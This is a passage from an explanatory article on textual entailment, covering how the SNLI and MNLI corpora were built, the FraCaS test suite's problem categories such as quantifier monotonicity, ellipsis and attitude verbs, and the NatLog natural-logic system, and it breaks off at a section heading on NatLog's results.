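# The FraCaS test suite and whether textual entailment models capture compositional meaning and world knowledge

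## What are textual entailment, SNLI and MNLI?

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. A person or model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then usually labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, or neutral if the premise leaves the question open. Researchers in natural language processing use the task to test language understanding, reasoning that a system that understands a sentence should be able to tell what follows from it. Most papers treat "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE) and "natural language inference" (NLI) as synonyms for the task, though Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, prefers RTE because "inference" covers a much wider class of problems.

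Linguists who study meaning wrote the earliest widely available set of textual entailment problems, FraCaS, which appeared in January 1996. Its 346 short problems test whether a system draws the conclusions that the grammar and logic of a text license, but they are far too few to train a neural network. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI, 2017) are large enough, with about 570,000 and 433,000 labeled pairs. Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Models trained on these corpora soon scored well on them, and a dispute followed over what the scores mean. A model might score well by working out how the parts of a sentence combine into its meaning, which linguists call compositional semantics, and by using facts about the world, or it might rely on much shallower methods.

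The instructions for SNLI's crowd workers, from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), illustrate all three labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may not be puppies and there may not be a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

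### What an inference can depend on

Some inferences depend on sentence structure. In FraCaS, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey." But "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report," since a delegate may have finished late. Both problems delete "on time," so a system has to track how "some" or "no" affects the rest of the sentence.

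Other inferences depend on word meaning, or lexical knowledge. "Mickey is a small animal" contradicts "Mickey is a large animal" because "small" and "large" exclude each other. The sentences have the same structure, and a reader needs no facts about Mickey to see the contradiction.

World knowledge is the knowledge an inference needs beyond sentence structure and word meaning. For example, an SNLI worker wrote "A race car driver escaping danger" as an entailment of "A race car driver leaps from a burning car." The inference depends on knowing that staying in a burning car can injure or kill someone. The line between world knowledge and word meaning is not sharp, and someone could argue that danger is part of what "burning" means, but most cases are clearer.

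Many SNLI pairs depend on this kind of knowledge, at least by one count. *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* (Bowman, 2016) examines 100 test pairs by hand and identifies 49 that rely on an unstated everyday fact, 28 in which a relation between two words plays a part, and four in which the hypothesis replaces one quantifier (a word such as "three" or "some") with another. In one of the 49, the premise describes two children embracing, and the hypothesis describes two kids running down a highway. To see the contradiction, a reader must know that people who embrace face each other and that people run in the direction they face.

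*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) found a much lower share than Bowman did. It separates explicit entailments, which follow from word meaning and syntax, from implied ones, which also depend on something else, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or conversational conventions. The implied share was 9.33% in SNLI and 3.68% in MNLI. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Bowman's sample also included contradictions and neutral pairs, and he counted any everyday fact on which an inference relied. The gap is still wide enough that it is unclear how much world knowledge a model needs to do well on either corpus.

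### Two standards of "follows"

In linguistics and logic, entailment is strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines it in terms of possible worlds: a set of premises T entails a hypothesis h if and only if h is true in every possible world where every sentence of T is true. Similarly, T contradicts h if h is false in all of those worlds, and h is neutral if it is true in some and false in others. This definition keeps the English meanings of words fixed, whereas formal logic lets non-logical words mean anything, so "small" and "large" could both apply to the same animal.

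The other standard is what a typical reader would conclude. The European research network PASCAL adopted it for the RTE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005 with sentence pairs modeled on practical applications such as question answering. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organized the first challenge, defined the standard in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it, given ordinary background knowledge, and a very probable inference is enough. Their example pairs a text about a shootout at the Guadalajara airport in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. They labeled the pair true, though they point out that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. *The Seventh PASCAL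 Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (2011) similarly requires that a reader would infer the hypothesis to be "most likely true."

FraCaS follows the strict standard, and its problems even state facts that any reader would supply. *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, in which MacCartney recasts the original questions as premise and hypothesis pairs, includes a problem with the premise "A few committee members are from Sweden" and the conclusion that at least a few are from Scandinavia. The problem also lists as premises that committee members are people and that all people from Sweden are from Scandinavia. Neither of these extra premises would be necessary under the PASCAL rule.

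People do not always keep to the strict standard, even when asked to. Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues (*An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, 2017) gave 15 FraCaS problems to 46 people, most of them university staff, and told them to use only the information in the sentences. Participants mostly agreed with the suite where its answer was Yes or No. Their answers varied most where the suite's answer was Don't know. Some participants answered yes to those problems, possibly because they used background knowledge.

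SNLI and MNLI fall between the two standards, somewhat closer to PASCAL's. The people who checked SNLI's labels were told to choose "definitely correct" only if any photo that fits the premise would also fit the hypothesis, which is the possible-worlds test with photos in place of worlds. But the workers who wrote the hypotheses were told to use "what you know about the world," and the final label is whatever most annotators chose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* objects that such labels record what typical annotators perceive and give no norm for deciding whether an inference is correct.

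SNLI also departs from the strict standard by assuming that premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. Bowman and his co-authors wanted to settle cases like a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if there is one boat and are compatible if there are two. Because both sentences are meant to describe a single photo, annotators can nearly always assume one boat. In another SNLI example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction, although both sentences could be true of different cars. FraCaS does not assume a shared scene, which complicates any comparison between the suite and models trained on SNLI.

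### How crowd workers built the corpora

SNLI's premises are photo captions. Nearly all come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos from Flickr, but about 4,000 pairs from a pilot study use captions from another source. Roughly 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were shown captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The three labels therefore appear in almost equal numbers, and always giving the most common label, the majority baseline, is right about a third of the time.

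Bowman and colleagues then had about 10% of the pairs relabeled. Four more workers, from a pool of about 30 trusted workers, judged each of these pairs without seeing the original label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs, and the majority label became the gold label. All five agreed for 58%. The gold label matched the writer's intended label in 91.2% of cases. The test and development sets, of 10,000 pairs each, consist entirely of relabeled pairs, but more than nine in ten of the 550,152 training pairs carry only the writer's label. If the relabeled pairs are representative, relabeling would not confirm nearly one in eleven of the training labels.

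Captions describe visible scenes, and that limits what SNLI can test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, created MNLI to widen the range. Their premises come from ten genres of American English:

- face-to-face and telephone conversations
- government documents, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission report
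- non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, travel guides, articles from the online magazine Slate and short pieces on linguistics
- fiction

MNLI was otherwise built in much the same way as SNLI. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct about the situation described, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Four other workers relabeled each test and development pair. Agreement was almost identical to SNLI's, and the labels were unanimous for 58.2% of the relabeled pairs.

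The change of genre also changed the language in the pairs. Modal verbs such as "should" occur in under 1% of SNLI development pairs and 28% of MNLI's. Belief verbs such as "think" rise from under 1% to 19%, negation from 5% to 31%, and quantifiers from 33% to 63%. MNLI is therefore more relevant for studying logical vocabulary. Its training set includes only five of its ten genres, so its test set can measure performance separately on familiar genres ("matched") and new ones ("mismatched"). Both corpora have stayed in use longer than the models they were built for, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to test large language models.

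### How a classifier learns from the pairs

A trained entailment classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each of the three labels. During training, a program feeds it labeled pairs in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the given labels more probable. The program repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pairs until accuracy on the development set stops rising. The classifier receives no rules about quantifiers and no list of facts. It learns only regularities that help predict the labels, and these can include annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the workers' writing that reveal the label without any inference.

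Sentence encoders were the earliest neural models trained on SNLI. An encoder turns each sentence separately into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a small network compares the two vectors and picks a label. The simplest encoder adds up the vectors for the individual words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. An LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory, takes word order into account. In 2015 the LSTM reached 77.6% on SNLI's test set and the sum of word vectors 75.3%. A classifier without a neural network, based on informative words and word pairs, reached 78.2%.

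Attention models drop the requirement that each sentence fit into one vector before any comparison. For every word in one sentence, the model computes how relevant each word in the other sentence is, and compares the word with a blend weighted by those scores. "Bicycle" in the hypothesis can line up directly with "bike" in the premise. The best-known example is ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, which was roughly tied for the best result on SNLI in 2017. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM and two sentence encoders on each corpus that year and reported these test accuracies, in percent:

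| Model | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 36.5 | 35.6 |
| Sum of word vectors | 80.6 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| LSTM encoder, reading in both directions | 81.5 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| ESIM (attention) | 86.7 | 72.3 | 72.1 |

Fine-tuned models like BERT, released by Google researchers in 2018, came next. BERT is first trained to fill in hidden words in a very large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of labeled examples, here the entailment pairs. The model processes the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, and its many layers of attention let it interpret each word using every other word in both sentences. The accuracy of these models on MNLI came within a few percentage points of 88.7%, the rate at which individual annotators matched the gold label.

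These figures made the classifiers look competent. ESIM's accuracy on SNLI was close to the annotators' 89.0%, which is slightly inflated because each annotator's vote also counts toward the gold label. ESIM also did as well on unfamiliar MNLI genres as on familiar ones. On SNLI, however, a model that adds up word vectors and ignores word order scored less than one point below an encoder that reads the sentence in sequence, so few of the test pairs can have depended on who did what to whom.

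Accuracy also fell steeply when the test pairs came from another corpus. ESIM trained on MNLI scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the version trained on SNLI. The 2015 LSTM, trained on SNLI, scored 46.7% on SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs that also derive from captions of images and videos. That was below the 56.7% it would have scored by answering neutral every time. Bowman and colleagues suggested that slight differences in how the two projects presented the labeling task might explain the low score.

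Their error analysis also suggests that the models had trouble with sentence structure and world knowledge. The LSTM and the word-pair classifier both labeled the example of the driver leaping from the burning car neutral. Given a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man wearing padded arm protection, every model they examined labeled "A man bit a dog" an entailment. All of the models also mislabeled "A soup bowl prepares a woman" when the premise described a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup. Bowman and his co-authors expected that a model with explicit information about syntactic or semantic structure would do better on such cases.

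## What was FraCaS designed to test?

FraCaS is short for "A Framework for Computational Semantics," a European research project that ran from January 1994 to March 1996. Its members worked in Edinburgh, Cambridge, Amsterdam, Saarbrücken and Stuttgart, and came from different schools of formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning. According to Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik in *Testing the FraCaS test suite*, the project compared five theories. One was Discourse Representation Theory, which tracks the people and things that a text mentions.

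Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) published the test suite as a sixty-page chapter of *Using the Framework*, the project's report D16. They had no program to run it on, and software that draws inferences was outside the project's scope. They remarked in the report that no commercial application had a substantial semantic component. They wrote the suite as a partial description of what a language system should be able to do, which they were convinced went well beyond any system then running.

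FraCaS's creators wanted a fair way for funders, companies and developers to compare competing systems. They also thought writing a test forces people to decide which semantic abilities a system should have. Poliak contrasts FraCaS, which started from types of reasoning, with the application-driven PASCAL challenges.

### Why the tests are inferences

The FraCaS group chose inference because they believed that the ability to infer is part of understanding a sentence. Most semantic theories translate sentences into formal representations so that a person or a program can derive what follows from them, and a representation that nobody can reason with is useless. Some semanticists prefer theories that state the conditions under which a sentence is true, but Cooper and colleagues argue that testing these theories also requires inference. Someone has to describe a situation, work out whether the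 sentence follows from the description, and compare the result with what speakers say.

The argument is stronger for theories than for machines, because a theory makes its predictions through rules that anyone can inspect. A machine might reach the right answer in a way that has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. The FraCaS group saw a form of this risk and insisted that a fair suite must contain invalid inferences as well as valid ones, because otherwise it would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating." If every correct answer were Yes, a program that always answered Yes would get a perfect score.

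A program cannot always recognize an invalid inference. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some," is undecidable, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A program that searches systematically for a proof will eventually find one if it exists. If there is none, the program may search forever without being able to tell whether to stop. Cooper and colleagues considered limiting the suite to claims that either follow from the premises or contradict them, which would avoid much of the problem. They decided against this in the long run because people can recognize countless claims that do not follow from a text, and the group suspected that this ability matters as much as seeing what does follow. Many FraCaS problems therefore have the answer Don't know.

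The suite also had to be neutral between the theories, so the premises and the claim are in ordinary English. If the correct output had been a formula, the suite could have tested only systems that used that notation. This neutrality now lets researchers use FraCaS to test neural networks, which do not translate sentences into formulas.

### What a system may use

The premises are the only source of information unless a problem indicates otherwise, so the suite includes even obvious facts as premises, such as that people from Sweden are from Scandinavia.

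Some answers also depend on the meanings of individual words. In problem 258, the premise is "In March 1993 APCOM founded ITEL" (both companies are invented), and the question is whether ITEL existed in 1992. The answer is No, because founding a company brings it into existence. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they could not cleanly separate inferences that depend on structure from those that depend on vocabulary, and they mark the difference only occasionally. Separating them would take a deeper understanding of word meaning. A system can therefore get a FraCaS problem wrong because it doesn't know what a word means, as well as because it fails to combine meanings correctly.

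The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) repeats a criticism that the suite's restriction to constructions and word meanings is one of its more controversial features. Readers of real texts draw on much more than these. The restriction is still useful for studying sentence structure separately from world knowledge, although a few problems seem to need knowledge that no premise supplies.

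The group thought that solving the problems as printed would not prove very much. They described tasks ranging from textbook logic exercises, where one or a few premises all bear on the conclusion, to finding the relevant premises in a long text and ignoring the rest. People do the latter easily, but it slowed down the programs of the time. Nearly all the problems in the suite are of the textbook kind. Some looked so elementary to the group that they said a correct answer "should perhaps not be counted for very much."

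### The machine-readable version

In the 1996 report, each problem consists of one or more premises, a yes-no question, an answer in square brackets and sometimes a comment. MacCartney and Manning (2007) were the first to report a system's results on these problems, eleven years later. Around the same time, MacCartney converted the suite to machine-readable XML, and most later work uses that version.

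MacCartney wanted to compare statements with statements, so he added a hypothesis to each problem that restated its question. "Did an Irishman win a Nobel prize?" became "An Irishman won a Nobel prize." He converted the questions automatically and then corrected the results by hand. In twelve problems he had to change a key word, usually "any" to "some," to make the statement grammatical. Problems 107 and 109 share the premise "Just one accountant attended the meeting," and their questions were whether *any* accountants attended and whether *some* accountants did. As a result of the change, both have the hypothesis "Some accountants attended the meeting," but one is labeled yes and the other no, so no system can get both right.

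The file contains 346 problems and 536 premises. Of the problems, 192 (55.5%) have one premise, 122 have two, and 32 have three to five. In 1996, four of the 346 had no question, and MacCartney left them blank. Two others were general rules about "before" and "after," and he invented a problem to fit each.

| Group | Problems | With one premise |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized quantifiers | 80 | 50 |
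| Plurals | 33 | 24 |
| Anaphora | 28 | 6 |
| Ellipsis | 55 | 25 |
| Adjectives | 23 | 15 |
| Comparatives | 31 | 16 |
| Temporal reference | 75 | 39 |
| Verbs | 8 | 8 |
| Attitudes | 13 | 9 |

Classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI take one premise and one hypothesis, so they can only be used unchanged on the 192 single-premise problems. This leaves out most of the anaphora problems, since a pronoun usually refers to something in an earlier sentence.

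The original answer is Yes in 180 FraCaS problems (52%), Don't know in 94 (27%) and No in 31 (9%). The other 41 (12%) are blank or carry a qualification such as "Yes, on one reading." MacCartney used his own judgment to reduce most of these to a plain label. His labels are 203 yes, 98 unknown, 33 no and 12 undefined. A program that always answered yes would be right on 61% of the problems with a definite label, compared with about a third on SNLI or MNLI.

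### Quantifiers and monotonicity

A generalized quantifier relates two sets. In "Some delegates finished the survey," the sets are the delegates and the people who finished the survey. "Some" is true of two sets if they share a member, "no" if they share none, and "every" if the first set lies entirely inside the second.

Cooper and colleagues wrote 80 quantifier problems under five headings. Each heading has one problem for each of 16 quantifiers, including "an," "every," "at least three" and "at most ten." One heading is conservativity, the principle that "Q As are Bs" means the same as "Q As are As who are Bs." For example, it is enough to look at Italians to find out whether some Italians are tenors. In problem 001, the premise "An Italian became the world's greatest tenor" entails that there was an Italian who became the world's greatest tenor.

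The other four headings concern monotonicity, which is whether a sentence stays true when a more general or a more specific phrase replaces one of its phrases. A quantifier is upward monotone in a set if truth survives a move to a larger set, and downward monotone if truth survives a move to a smaller one. Problems 022 and 023 test the upward direction for "no" and "some":

| Problem | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
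|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | No delegate finished the report on time. | No delegate finished the report. | Don't know |
| 023 | Some delegates finished the survey on time. | Some delegates finished the survey. | Yes |

Let A be the set of delegates, B the set of people who finished on time, and C the set of people who finished at all. Everyone who finished on time also finished, so B is a subset of C. Deleting "on time" replaces B with the larger set C.

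For "some," the premise means that A ∩ B is not empty, so at least one delegate finished on time. That delegate is also in C, so A ∩ C is not empty and the hypothesis follows.

For "no," the premise means that A ∩ B is empty. A ∩ C may or may not be empty, since a delegate who finished late would be in C but not in B, so the answer is Don't know.

Adding "on time" instead of deleting it reverses the results. Delegates who finished the survey may have finished it late, so the answer to problem 039 is Don't know. But if no delegate finished the report, none finished it on time, so the answer to problem 038, "Did any delegate finish the report on time?", is No.

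Word overlap cannot distinguish problem 022 from problem 023. Each premise has seven words and each hypothesis has five, all of which occur in the premise in the same order. A program that judges entailment by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise gives both pairs a perfect score, so it gets one of them wrong whatever threshold it uses. MacCartney and Manning observed that the robust but imprecise systems of the PASCAL challenges were "easily confounded" by inferences of this kind.

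A special rule for the word "no" would fix this pair but would not cover "every", which is downward monotone in its first set and upward monotone in its second. If every resident of the North American continent can travel freely within Europe, then every Canadian resident can (066), but the reverse does not hold (050). In the second set, a phrase can instead be replaced with a more general one. Problem 018 has a premise that every person with the right to live in Europe can travel freely within it, so "Every European has the right to live in Europe" entails that every European can travel freely there. The reverse inference fails (034). A system therefore has to identify the quantifier and use the structure of the sentence to determine which of the quantifier's two sets a phrase belongs to.

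The suite's answers give the following pattern, where each cell shows which kind of replacement keeps the sentence true:

| Quantifier | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| some, several, at least three | more general | more general |
| every, all, each | more specific | more general |
| no, few, at most ten | more specific | more specific |
| most, many | neither | more general |

MacCartney questioned two of these entries. The FraCaS group treated "many" as neither upward nor downward in its first set, which makes sense if "many" means a large proportion. If it means a large number, "many British delegates" should entail "many delegates." The group treated "few" as downward in its first set, which makes sense only if "few" means a small number. It apparently read "many" as a proportion and "few" as a count.

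Monotonicity also determines which inferences a system can draw from its knowledge of words. Cooper and colleagues discuss inferring "Everyone moved" from "Everyone danced," which requires knowing that dancing involves moving. That fact does not justify inferring "No-one moved" from "No-one danced." A model that knew every relation between words could still make this mistake if it did not track the position in which a word occurs.

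### Plurals, anaphora and ellipsis

The 33 plural problems depend on whether a statement about a group holds of each of its members. "The chairman read out the items on the agenda" entails that he read out every item (problem 090). "The people who were at the meeting voted for a new chairman" does not entail that everyone there voted, because some may have abstained (091). Both sentences contain "the" with a plural noun, and the FraCaS group said it was unclear whether the noun phrase or the verb causes the difference. Plurals without "the" can also express a tendency. If "University graduates make poor stock-market traders" is true and Smith is a graduate, it follows that he is likely to make a poor trader (101), but not that he will (102).

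Anaphora is the use of a word, often a pronoun, whose reference comes from elsewhere in the text. The 28 problems in this group test whether a system finds the right antecedent. In one pair, two out of ten machines are missing, and the next sentence is "They have been removed." It follows that two machines have been removed (124). The text leaves open whether the other eight have been removed (125), because "they" cannot refer to a group that the reader can identify only by subtraction.

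Some of the anaphora problems come from disputes between theories. "Every customer who owns a computer has a service contract for it" is a donkey sentence, named after a textbook example about farmers and donkeys. "A computer" usually means at least one, but here it has to cover every computer a customer owns, and a simple translation into logic leaves "it" referring to nothing. In the suite, it follows that MFI, a customer, has a contract for all its computers if it owns exactly one (134) or several (135). But when the sentence is about executives who brought their laptop to a meeting, and Smith owns five laptops, the answer to whether Smith took all five is Don't know (136). Cooper and colleagues attribute this to tense and plausibility, though plausibility is hard to reconcile with their rule that the premises are the only source of information.

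Problem 137 was written to catch systems that count pairs of a company and a computer when they should count companies. It describes 100 companies. One of them, ICM, owns 150 computers and has no service contracts, and the other 99 own one computer each and have a contract for it. The question is whether most companies that own a computer have a service contract for it, and the answer is Yes, because 99 of the 100 do. Some ways of handling donkey sentences make "most" range over the pairs. Only 99 of the 249 pairs involve a contract, so a system that counted pairs would wrongly answer No.

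Ellipsis is the omission of words that a reader can restore, and 55 problems test whether a system restores the right ones. From "John spoke to Mary at four o'clock. So did Bill," it follows that Bill spoke to Mary at four o'clock (problem 144). This does not follow if the time is given only in a separate sentence after "So did Bill" (problem 143).

Sentences with missing words are harder to interpret when those words include a pronoun. "Smith represents his company and so does Jones" can mean that Jones represents Jones's company (182) or Smith's (183), and the suite accepts each "on one reading." With two pronouns, as in "Smith claimed he had costed his proposal and so did Jones," there are four combinations. Jones may have claimed that Jones costed Jones's proposal, that Jones costed Smith's, or that Smith costed Smith's (185 to 187), but no reading allows him to have claimed that Smith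 costed Jones's (188). A system that interpreted each pronoun independently would accept all four.

Programs that fill a gap by copying an earlier phrase fail on another case. In "Bill spoke to everyone that John did," the phrase to copy into the gap after "did" is "spoke to everyone that John did," which contains the gap, so every copy has a new gap. The reader still understands that if John spoke to Mary, Bill did too (173).

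### Adjectives and comparatives

A noun usually still applies when an adjective is added to it, so a genuine diamond is a diamond (197). "Former" is an exception. The suite's answer to whether a former university student is a university student is "No/Don't know" rather than a plain "No," because the person may have enrolled again (198).

FraCaS has 23 problems on adjectives. Some depend on the fact that whether something counts as large or small depends on what it is compared with. If all mice are small animals and Mickey is a large mouse, Mickey is not a large animal (210). A system that treated "large" as simply true or false of Mickey would conclude that he is. The FraCaS group also distinguished adjectives by whether the description of the comparison class matters. Suppose that all legal authorities are law lecturers and vice versa. Then all fat legal authorities are fat law lecturers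 (214), but it does not follow that all competent legal authorities are competent law lecturers (215), because someone can be good at law and bad at lecturing.

The 31 comparative problems require a system to treat comparisons as relations between degrees or amounts. "The PC-6082 is faster than the ITEL-XZ" does not determine whether the PC-6082 is fast, because both machines may be slow (221). Given the further premise that the ITEL-XZ is fast, the PC-6082 must be fast too (220). In the suite, "as fast as" means "at least as fast as", so if the PC-6082 is as fast as the ITEL-XZ, it cannot be slower (229) but may be faster (228).

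Comparisons between numbers work similarly. "ITEL won more orders than APCOM did" entails that ITEL won some orders (230). It does not entail that APCOM won any (231), because APCOM may have won none. If APCOM won ten, ITEL won at least eleven (232). The last answer depends on arithmetic and on orders coming in whole numbers, neither of which is a premise.

### Time, verbs and attitudes

Temporal reference is the second largest group, with 75 problems. Much of it concerns the difference between states, which hold throughout a period, and events with an end point. If ITEL has been in Birmingham since 1992 and it is now 1996, ITEL was there in 1993 (252). But if ITEL has developed a new editor since 1992, it could have done so in any of those years, so whether it did in 1993 is unknown (253).

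Whether an event has a built-in end point also affects inferences with "before" and "after." In FraCaS, if Smith swam to the shore before Jones swam to the shore, then Jones swam to the shore after Smith did (270). But if Smith swam before Jones swam, it does not follow that Jones swam after Smith swam (269). Swimming has no built-in end point, so Smith may have started first and still been swimming when Jones stopped.

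Other temporal problems require several steps. In problem 317, sixteen representatives have all read a report, no two at the same time, and none in less than half a day. They therefore needed at least eight days, which is more than a week. Cooper and colleagues warned that reasoning about time also draws on theories of action and causation and on general world knowledge. Two of the items without a question illustrate this. One reads "Smith lost some files. They were destroyed when her hard disk crashed." Readers understand that the crash came first, although it is mentioned second, and the group offered no rule for deriving this order from the grammar.

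The verb group has only eight problems, all with one premise. Five also test the difference between completed and uncompleted events. "ITEL built MTALK in 1993" entails that ITEL finished MTALK that year (326), but "ITEL was building MTALK in 1993" does not (327). The other three concern verbs with a plural subject. If Smith and Jones left the meeting, Smith left it (331). If Smith, Anderson and Jones met, a group of people met (333). The suite has no question about whether Smith met, and "Smith met" would hardly make sense on its own.

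The last group, attitudes, consists of 13 problems about verbs that report what someone knows, believes, tries or sees. They test whether the embedded statement must be true. "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992" entails that ITEL won it (334). With "believed" in place of "knew", the answer is Don't know (335). "Managed to win" entails winning (336), but "tried to win" does not (337). Each pair differs in a single verb, so word overlap again doesn't help predict the answer. The original version of problem 335 listed five verbs, "believed / said / denied / feared / hoped," and MacCartney kept only the first, so results on his file don't cover the other four.

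Seven of the attitude problems concern "see." If Smith saw Jones sign the contract, then Jones signed it (342). If Jones is also the chairman of ITEL, then Smith saw the chairman of ITEL sign it (343), whether or not Smith knew he was the chairman. But if Jones's heart was beating when he signed, it does not follow that Smith saw it beat (341). After "saw," one description of a person can replace another description of the same person, but one event cannot replace another just because they happened at the same time.

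### What the suite leaves out

Cooper and colleagues said that the list omits the great majority of inference patterns and does not settle what a finished test should look like. A suite of inferences also cannot test whether a system rejects unacceptable English, such as "John was in Paris yesterday. So did Bill," because such text supports no inferences. *Computational Semantics and Evaluation Benchmark for Interrogative Sentences via Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (2023) points out that FraCaS has no section on the meaning of questions, although it poses its problems as questions.

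*A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019) describes the FraCaS problems as drawn from the literature on formal semantics, and the number of problems on each topic reflects what semanticists were debating. Ellipsis has almost seven times as many problems as verbs, which tells us little about how often either matters in ordinary text. The FraCaS group knew this and wanted to measure how frequent each phenomenon is in different genres. They planned to find real passages that match the test premises, build sample systems that pass the tests, and write versions in other languages.

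CLASP, a research center in Gothenburg, hosts translations of FraCaS into Farsi, German, Greek and Mandarin from a 2012 pilot project built on MacCartney's file. Cooper, Chatzikyriakidis and Dobnik found surprisingly few problems in reproducing the original answers. *A French Version of the FraCaS Test Suite*, by Amblard, Beysson and colleagues, adds a French translation and tests the answers on French speakers.

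## How do systems built on logic solve FraCaS problems?

Some logic-based systems turn the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits and track how each one affects the meaning. Linguists call this approach natural logic because it works on English sentences without translating them into formulas. Other systems do translate them, then use a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check whether the hypothesis follows. People wrote the inference rules for both kinds of system by hand, so neither kind needs hundreds of thousands of labeled pairs.

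### The seven relations of natural logic

MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, tested a natural logic system called NatLog on FraCaS. Earlier versions of natural logic dealt only with containment. They could explain why "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey," but could not represent two sentences that exclude each other, so they could not account for problems whose answer is No.

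The theory behind NatLog, which MacCartney and Manning set out in *An extended model of natural logic*, adds exclusion. Any two sets divide the world into four regions: things in both sets, things only in the first, things only in the second, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 16 patterns. Nine of these arise only if one of the sets is empty or contains everything, and ordinary words rarely have such meanings. The remaining seven are NatLog's relations:

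| Relation | Example | How the two sets relate | FraCaS answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | They are the same. | Yes |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | The first lies inside the second. | Yes |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | The second lies inside the first. | Don't know |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | They do not overlap, and together they include everything. | No |
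| Alternation | cat, dog | They do not overlap, and some things are in neither. | No |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | They overlap, and together they include everything. | Don't know |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | Any other case. | Don't know |

The relations also apply to sentences if each sentence stands for the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Two sentences are in alternation, for example, if they cannot both be true but can both be false. A system can answer a problem once it has found the relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

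### Problem 038 step by step

The premise of problem 038 is "No delegate finished the report," and the hypothesis is "Some delegate finished the report on time." Inserting "on time" and replacing "no" with "some" turns the premise into the hypothesis.

Each edit has a relation that depends only on the words involved. Adding a modifier usually makes a phrase more specific, so the relation of "finished the report" to "finished the report on time" is reverse entailment. The relation of "no" to "some" is negation, since exactly one of "no delegate finished" and "some delegate finished" must be true.

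NatLog then works out how the edit affects the whole sentence, a step called projection. "Some" preserves the direction of entailment, and "no" reverses it. "On time" falls within the scope of "no," so the reverse entailment from adding it becomes forward entailment. If no delegate finished the report, then no delegate finished it on time. "No" is not in the scope of any other operator, so replacing it with "some" still gives negation.

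The last step is to join the relations, which means working out how the first sentence relates to the third from how each relates to the second.

| Sentence | Edit | Relation of the edit | After projection | Relation of the premise to this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate finished the report. | | | | equivalence |
| No delegate finished the report on time. | insert "on time" | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |
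| Some delegate finished the report on time. | replace "no" with "some" | negation | negation | alternation |

Combining forward entailment with negation gives alternation. Whenever the premise is true, the middle sentence is also true, and the hypothesis is true only when the middle sentence is false. The premise and the hypothesis therefore cannot both be true, so the answer is No. They can both be false if a delegate finished late.

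Making the edits in the other order also gives alternation. "No delegate finished the report" is the negation of "Some delegate finished the report," and inserting "on time" under "some" gives reverse entailment. Negation joined with reverse entailment is alternation. MacCartney and Manning found that different orders usually agree, but they have no formal guarantee that the method is sound.

Projection also distinguishes problem 022 from problem 023. Both delete "on time," an edit that gives forward entailment. That relation is unchanged under "some" (023) but becomes reverse entailment under "no" (022).

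If a sentence contains several words that reverse entailment, each one reverses the direction in turn. "Pants" entails "clothes." "Without" reverses that entailment and "nobody" reverses it back, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes."

A few words need special rules when an edit deletes them. Deleting "managed to" gives equivalence, so "managed to win" entails "won" (problem 336). Deleting "attempted to" gives reverse entailment. The same rule for "tried to" correctly gives "Don't know" for problem 337.

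### How well NatLog does

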